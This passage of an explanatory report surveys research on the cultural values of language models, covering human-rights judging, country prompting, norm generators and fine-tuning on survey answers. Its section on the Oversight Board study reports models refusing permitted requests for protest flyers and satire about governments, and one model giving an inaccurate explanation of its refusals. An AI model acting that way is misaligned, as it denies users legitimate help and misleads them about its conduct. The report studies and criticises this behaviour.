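Local preferences can conflict with human rights even when no government is involved. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) put World Values Survey questions to five older models. Three models then judged whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or one of three regional charters, for Southeast Asia, the Arab countries and Africa. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three judged it to be one. People checked 150 of the verdicts and found 91 per cent correct.

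Zhou and colleagues report that answers from models less aligned with WEIRD countries were 2 to 4 percentage points more likely to violate human rights than those from GPT-4, the best performer. Under the Universal Declaration, the judges found violations in 11.9 per cent of GPT-4's answers, 14.0 per cent of those from Qwen, a Chinese model, and 15.6 per cent of those from BLOOM, a model trained on 46 languages. GPT-3.5 was among the models closest to WEIRD countries, yet its rate was 13.9 per cent, almost the same as Qwen's. Under the Southeast Asian charter, GPT-3.5 had the highest rate of the five models (16.7 per cent), and Qwen's rate was close to GPT-4's.

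Five models are too few to establish a trend, and BLOOM's result has a simpler explanation. A weak model that answers partly at random will match WEIRD countries less closely and also agree with more discriminatory statements. Some verdicts are also doubtful. When asked how often opposition candidates in "this country" are prevented from running, GPT-4 and BLOOM replied "fairly often", and the judges counted that as a violation of political rights, even though reporting an abuse doesn't mean approving of it.

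Perfect cultural alignment can conflict with women's rights, regardless of which of the five models is the most Western. When the survey asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, 91 per cent of New Zealanders said never, compared with only 23 per cent of people in Tajikistan. A model that matched Tajik answers perfectly would usually say that wife-beating can sometimes be justified.

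### When a local norm is a government's rule

A more common worry is that respect for local norms will turn into deference to governments. A ban on insulting the king is a state's order, not a norm, but outsiders can find it hard to tell the two apart. People may not say in public, or even in a survey, what the law could punish them for saying.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tests ten models from six companies for such deference. The Board reviews Meta's content decisions and gets its money from a trust that Meta funds but does not control. Its researchers chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each place they picked four targets, such as a named leader or the government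 as a whole. They made seven requests about each target, five times each. Two requests were for criticism, as a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, three were for a yes-or-no opinion, and two were for material that justified or joked about violence.

The models refused 14 per cent of the requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive governments and 34 per cent of those about the restrictive ones. They refused 41 per cent of the requests for an opinion about each group, and nearly all the requests about violence. The gap also varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16 per cent of the requests for criticism of permissive governments and 59 per cent of those for criticism of restrictive ones, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none and 30 per cent respectively. Grok 4 Fast, from xAI, never refused.

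All the requests were in English and came from an address in Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply, so the models weren't adapting to a user in a country with those laws. A model could have refused to help a person in Brisbane make a flyer for a legal protest against the Saudi government, even though Saudi law would not have required it to refuse. Social media companies can act more narrowly by blocking a post only in the country that forbids it.

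The Board cannot say why the gap exists. It may come from the training text, later training or deliberate company policy, and the models' own explanations are unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a flyer against Turkey's president, saying it made no such flyers about any political figure "regardless of country", yet it produced every flyer requested against Donald Trump and King Charles III. The results for Taiwan are also hard to explain by law alone. Taiwan has robust protections for free speech, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 per cent of the requests about it, compared with 7.5 per cent for the other permissive places. The model may be avoiding subjects that its training text treats as sensitive, regardless of the law.

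Some of the caution may be meant to protect the user. Among the answers that advised against protesting, the model's reasoning mentioned risk in 57 per cent of those about restrictive governments and 12 per cent of those about permissive ones. Warning against protest because of the risk is sensible for a user in Riyadh but much less so for one in Brisbane, and the models had no information about where the user was.

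The Oversight Board concludes that companies should measure such requests against international human rights law, which strongly protects political speech, and should publish how they respond to government demands. The main objection is that these standards are contested. Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule when the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948. Zhou and colleagues describe how the African charter gives more weight to collective rights, and the Southeast Asian and Arab charters to state sovereignty and local values. State practice also differs from the standards. The Board cites a UNESCO count of 160 countries where defamation is still a crime. Even the two researchers who checked Zhou and colleagues' verdicts disagreed on 12 per cent of them, mostly over gender equality and discrimination. Companies' own limits, such as OpenAI's red lines, have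 a further weakness because the companies write them themselves.

This reply is stronger on some questions than others. One survey statement is that men, not women, should provide for the family. The judges treated agreement as a violation of equal rights in marriage, but many couples who live this way would deny that anyone's rights are at stake. A model that lays out the range of reasonable views can serve people on both sides. The reply is much weaker when a government wants protection from criticism. Disagreement about what human rights require doesn't make the government a better judge of its citizens' values, especially where it punishes dissent. Even if a country's law deserved deference at home, that would be no reason to apply it to a user in Australia.

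When most people in a country hold a view that conflicts with basic rights, a model's response should depend on what the user has asked for. A researcher who wants to know how people in Tajikistan answered the question about wife-beating should get the true figures. A woman there who asks what to do about a violent husband needs advice that puts her safety first, even if most of her neighbours would condone the violence.

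## Changing the model and checking the result

### Where the skew enters

A developer who wants to change a model's cultural default needs to know which stage of training produced it. Adding web text from more countries may help if the default comes from pretraining. If it comes from fine-tuning, developers can change a much smaller set of examples.

In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked eight models open questions in 24 languages on 66 cultural topics, from etiquette to film. The questions named no place, and another model listed the countries in each answer. On average, 66 per cent of the references were to a country where the language of the question is official. Among the remaining references, Japan was the most common country for five models and the United States for two, with a tie for the other model.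 Even in English, the models referred to Japan 2,893 times and to the United States 2,028 times.

This doesn't contradict the evidence that models' values lean Western. A model can use the tea ceremony as its example of a ritual and still answer a question about divorce the way an American would.

To find which training stage was responsible, the researchers compared base and instruction-tuned versions of eight open models, in English only. Average mentions of Japan rose from 148 in the base versions to 341 in the tuned ones, with an increase in every pair. Average mentions of the United States rose from 299 to 343, but increased in only four pairs and fell in the other four. Tuned versions also mentioned India, Egypt and Russia less often on average.

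The developers of OLMo, a family of open models, also publish versions from intermediate stages of training. The biggest change between these versions came with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. In one small OLMo model, mentions of the United States rose from 97 to 520 at that stage, and later training raised them only to 566.

Base models are poor at following instructions, so Fernandez de Landa and colleagues gave them a prompt with worked examples. They still left many more questions unanswered than the tuned models did. When the tuned OLMo models received the same prompt, the concentration on a few countries largely remained, so the prompt does not explain all of it. Mor-Lan and colleagues also found a stronger American default after instruction tuning. These results make it sensible to examine the fine-tuning examples first.

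### Naming a country in the prompt

Country prompting is the easiest remedy to apply because it needs no training. Tao and colleagues found that it helped in most countries, while Khan and colleagues found that even an optimised prompt left models' answers far from those of the people they were meant to match. Part of the disagreement may come from wording. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of asking the same 101 World Values Survey questions, using 13 pairs of language and country, such as Arabic and Jordan.

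They measured how far each model's answer was from the country's answers, first with a plain English prompt and then with each of the four prompts. The table shows the average reduction in distance. Jordan stands for whichever country the prompt named. A negative number means the model's answers moved further from the country's.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
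|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, no country | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from Jordan" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from Jordan" | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, which did about equally well with all three country prompts. The gains were modest. GPT-5.4's distance fell by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Gemini's gain was slightly larger, but it covers only the 79 per cent of questions Gemini answered, and many of its refusals were in Arabic. Each model gave one answer per question, so its distance could not reach zero where people disagreed. The test therefore measures steerable pluralism rather than distributional pluralism.

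When the user only mentioned a country, GPT-5.4's answers came hardly any closer to those of people in that country. They moved an average distance of 0.166 from its answers to plain English prompts, compared with 0.137 when only the language was changed to the local one. A closer match isn't necessarily what such a user wants, since someone from Jordan may disagree with most Jordanians.

The prompts worked best where differences between countries are large and well known. GPT-5.4's predictions improved most on religion and science (0.187), but it overestimated Indians' trust in institutions and missed how high that trust is in China. Its predictions for Great Britain improved by only 0.010, and Qwen's predictions for Great Britain, Canada and the United States were worse than its plain English answers. A model that relies on broad contrasts may do well on such a test and still give users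 a stereotype.

Local models did no better. When asked for predictions, Jais, which was built for Arabic, gave answers slightly further from those of Arab countries (−0.022), while GPT-5.4's answers moved closer (0.114). But Jais is a small model, so its size may explain this result better than its local training does.

### Supplying the norm in writing

Including a norm in the prompt may help a model that has learned the norm but doesn't apply it. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. The first, a norm generator, takes the user's request and lists the norms that apply. The second answers the request with those norms added to its input. Only the generator needs training, so developers can pair it with many models. In one example, a user asks for advice about sunscreen, and the added norm leads the second model to recommend suitable clothing as well.

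The training data came from 610 norms in 124 countries and regions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote scenes based on these norms, in which a person followed the norm, broke it or had not yet acted. The generator learned to state the norm behind each scene. Training on all three kinds of scene should teach it not to mistake what a person does for what the community expects.

The main test used 483 questions from SafeWorld, a collection of cultural queries with reference norms. A judge model picked out each response's claims about norms and checked them against the reference. *Coverage* is the share of responses with at least one matching claim. *Faithfulness* is the average share of a response's claims that match. A small Qwen model by itself scored 52.4 per cent for coverage and 31.7 for faithfulness. With NORMCRAFT, it scored 76.8 and 53.2. Fine-tuning the small model directly on the same scenes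 raised these scores only to 58.8 and 39.1.

Most of the gain in coverage did not depend on training the generator. Before training, the generator, which is about twice the size of the answering model, already raised coverage to 72.7 per cent. Two people who checked responses to 50 of the questions put coverage at 51 per cent without norms, 73 per cent with NORMCRAFT and 75 per cent with an untrained generator that had seen three examples. These results are good evidence for writing the norms down first but weak evidence that the generator needs special training. The norms also have to fit the question. Adding similar norms retrieved from the training data to the prompt made coverage fall slightly below 52.4 per cent.

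On CultureBank, which uses descriptions of culture from online communities, NORMCRAFT barely changed coverage and improved faithfulness less than direct fine-tuning did. Of the fourteen answering models tested on SafeWorld, the smallest gained the most, so the method may add less to a leading model.

Coverage also increases when a response mentions a norm, whether or not the user wants to follow it. NORMCRAFT offers a form of steerable pluralism between countries, but a user who rejects the local custom may still get advice based on it.

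### Training on survey answers

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and a small experiment can be quick. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) fine-tuned models in under 15 minutes on a single processor. They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

Researchers first asked models to answer as 63 kinds of people from China, Slovakia and the United States, defined by sex, age and education. Each answer rated how important God is in that person's life, from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained Bielik, a Polish model, on the five groups it matched worst, all American. The training examples were each group's most common answers to 236 other questions, none about religion.

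Bielik's average distance from those five groups fell by 16.8 per cent, even though religion was not in the training data. However, the training seems to have raised its answers for almost everyone. Slovaks are nearly as religious as Americans on this question, and Bielik's match with them improved by 10.4 per cent. Just over half of the Chinese respondents had chosen the lowest number, and its match with Chinese groups worsened by 50.2 per cent. Before training, Bielik's five worst-matched groups were all American, and afterwards they were all Chinese. The average change across the 58 groups outside the training set was small and not statistically significant, so an overall score would not have shown how much worse the match with Chinese groups had become.

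The same method failed on Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model. Training it on the five Chinese groups it matched worst increased its distance from four of them. The test used only one question, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, but they show that improving the match for one group can worsen it for another.

Training on the most common answer also gives a model no reason to learn the others. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, instead trained a small Llama model on the full distribution of answers, using the cross-entropy loss:

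L = − Σₓ Σᵥ P(v | x) log Q(v | x)

Here P(v | x) is the share of people who chose answer v to question x, and Q(v | x) is the probability the model gives that answer. Training adjusts the model to minimise L. Suppose that 70 per cent of people choose A and 30 per cent choose B. If the model gives A a probability of 0.7, the loss for that question is −0.7 log 0.7 − 0.3 log 0.3, or about 0.61 with natural logarithms. If it gives A a probability of 0.9, the loss rises to about 0.76, because the model now gives B too little probability. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the human shares, which is what distributional pluralism calls for.

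Jo used 1,506 questions from American opinion surveys and set some aside for testing. The average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.22 before training to 0.13 on the unseen questions, almost as low as on the training questions (0.12). But adjusting temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, reduced the distance to 0.17 without fine-tuning. Much of the improvement may therefore come from less extreme probabilities rather than better knowledge of public opinion.

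In a separate experiment, training on one topic brought the model closer to people's answers on nearly every other topic. One of the largest gains was on questions about trust in institutions, after training on questions about politics. All the respondents were American, so the result doesn't show that training on one country's answers helps with another's.

### Training for a range of views

None of these methods teaches a model to set out several reasonable views in one answer, as Overton pluralism requires. An early attempt, Modular Pluralism (2024), had a main model combine comments from several smaller models, each trained to represent a different community. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) trained a single small model to set out several views by itself.

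In their method, the model writes several answers to the same question. A program gives each answer a reward, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The reward has three parts:

R = α₁ × coverage + α₂ × uniqueness + format

*Coverage* is the share of views on a reference list that the answer includes. A second model measures how similar each view in the answer is to each view on the list. Two views match only if each is the other's closest counterpart and their similarity passes a threshold. *Uniqueness* is the number of distinct views in the answer divided by the total number it lists. α₁ and α₂ are the weights on coverage and uniqueness. *Format* adds at most 0.2 for a consistent layout, with a list of views followed by a summary for the user.

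Suppose the reference list has five views and the answer lists four, two of which make the same point in different words. If the answer matches three reference views, coverage is 3/5, or 0.6. Uniqueness is 3/4, or 0.75, so repeating a popular view lowers the reward.

Fu and colleagues tested whether answers about new situations included the views on reference lists. A small Qwen model's average score was 16.6 with an ordinary prompt, 27.2 when explicitly prompted for several views, and 46.7 after training. The trained model also beat Modular Pluralism by 19.1 per cent in relative terms. Prompting for several views is not enough for a model of this size, though a larger one might need less help.

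The reward doesn't penalise an unreasonable view as long as it differs from the others. It also ignores how many people hold each view, so it doesn't prevent false balance. A model wrote the original views in the reference lists and people reviewed them. Fu and colleagues then used models to remove duplicates and add more views. High coverage shows that an answer matches these lists, but people from the communities concerned might list different views.

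### A closer match with less diversity

Fine-tuning can bring a model's answers closer to survey answers on average while making its answers for different people almost identical. Zhang, Xu and Zhang measured both effects in six small models in *Aligned but Flattened* (2026). They gave each model descriptions of individual World Values Survey respondents from 14 countries, including their age, education and marital status, and asked it to answer 31 questions as each person. They then fine-tuned the models on answers from other respondents and repeated the test.

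Both measures use the similarity between two answers. For unordered options, similarity is 1 if the answers are the same and 0 if they differ. On an ordered scale, closer answers have a higher similarity. For example, 2 and 3 on a five-point scale have a similarity of 0.75. *Alignment* is the average similarity between the model's answer and the real person's. *Diversity* is the average of one minus the similarity between the model's answers for people from different countries. Both are multiplied by 100.

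After fine-tuning, alignment rose in all six models, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points, but their answers became less diverse. The models' diversity scores were between 17.5 and 31.2 before fine-tuning and below 11 afterwards, compared with 37.9 for real people's answers. In one version of Gemma 2, alignment rose by only 2.2 points while diversity fell from 17.5 to 0.5, so the model gave almost the same answers whichever country the person came from.

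The alignment score can favour this outcome. Suppose 60 per cent of people choose A and 40 per cent choose B, and nothing in their descriptions shows who chose which. A model that always answers A is right 60 per cent of the time. A model that answers A and B in the correct proportions is right only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), although it represents the population better. The fine-tuned models chose the most common human answer more often than people did. The researchers also link the loss of diversity to a general tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions, but their evidence for this is less direct.

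### What to test after a change

Developers should test a changed model on questions it did not see in training, preferably on a different topic. Czolgowski and Iyasele did this by leaving religion out of the training data. Their results also show why developers should report scores for each country and for groups within it, including groups that the training was not meant to affect. With every alignment score, developers should also report how diverse the model's answers are, compared with the diversity of real people's answers.

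A change in survey answers may not carry over to conversation. Jo asked the model eight open questions before and after training on opinion surveys, including what it thought about the death penalty and universal healthcare. Its replies showed no discernible difference. The training had changed which letter the model chose in a multiple-choice question, but apparently not the opinions it gave when a user asked for them. Developers therefore need to test conversations as well as survey answers.

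Training can also damage abilities unrelated to culture. The model that Huang and colleagues trained on the public's constitution kept its scores in general knowledge and mathematics, but Jo's survey training lowered general-knowledge scores in almost every subject shown. In a second experiment, Jo trained the same small model on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*. Its general-knowledge scores rose, but it left about a third of its short stories unfinished and told jokes without their punchlines.
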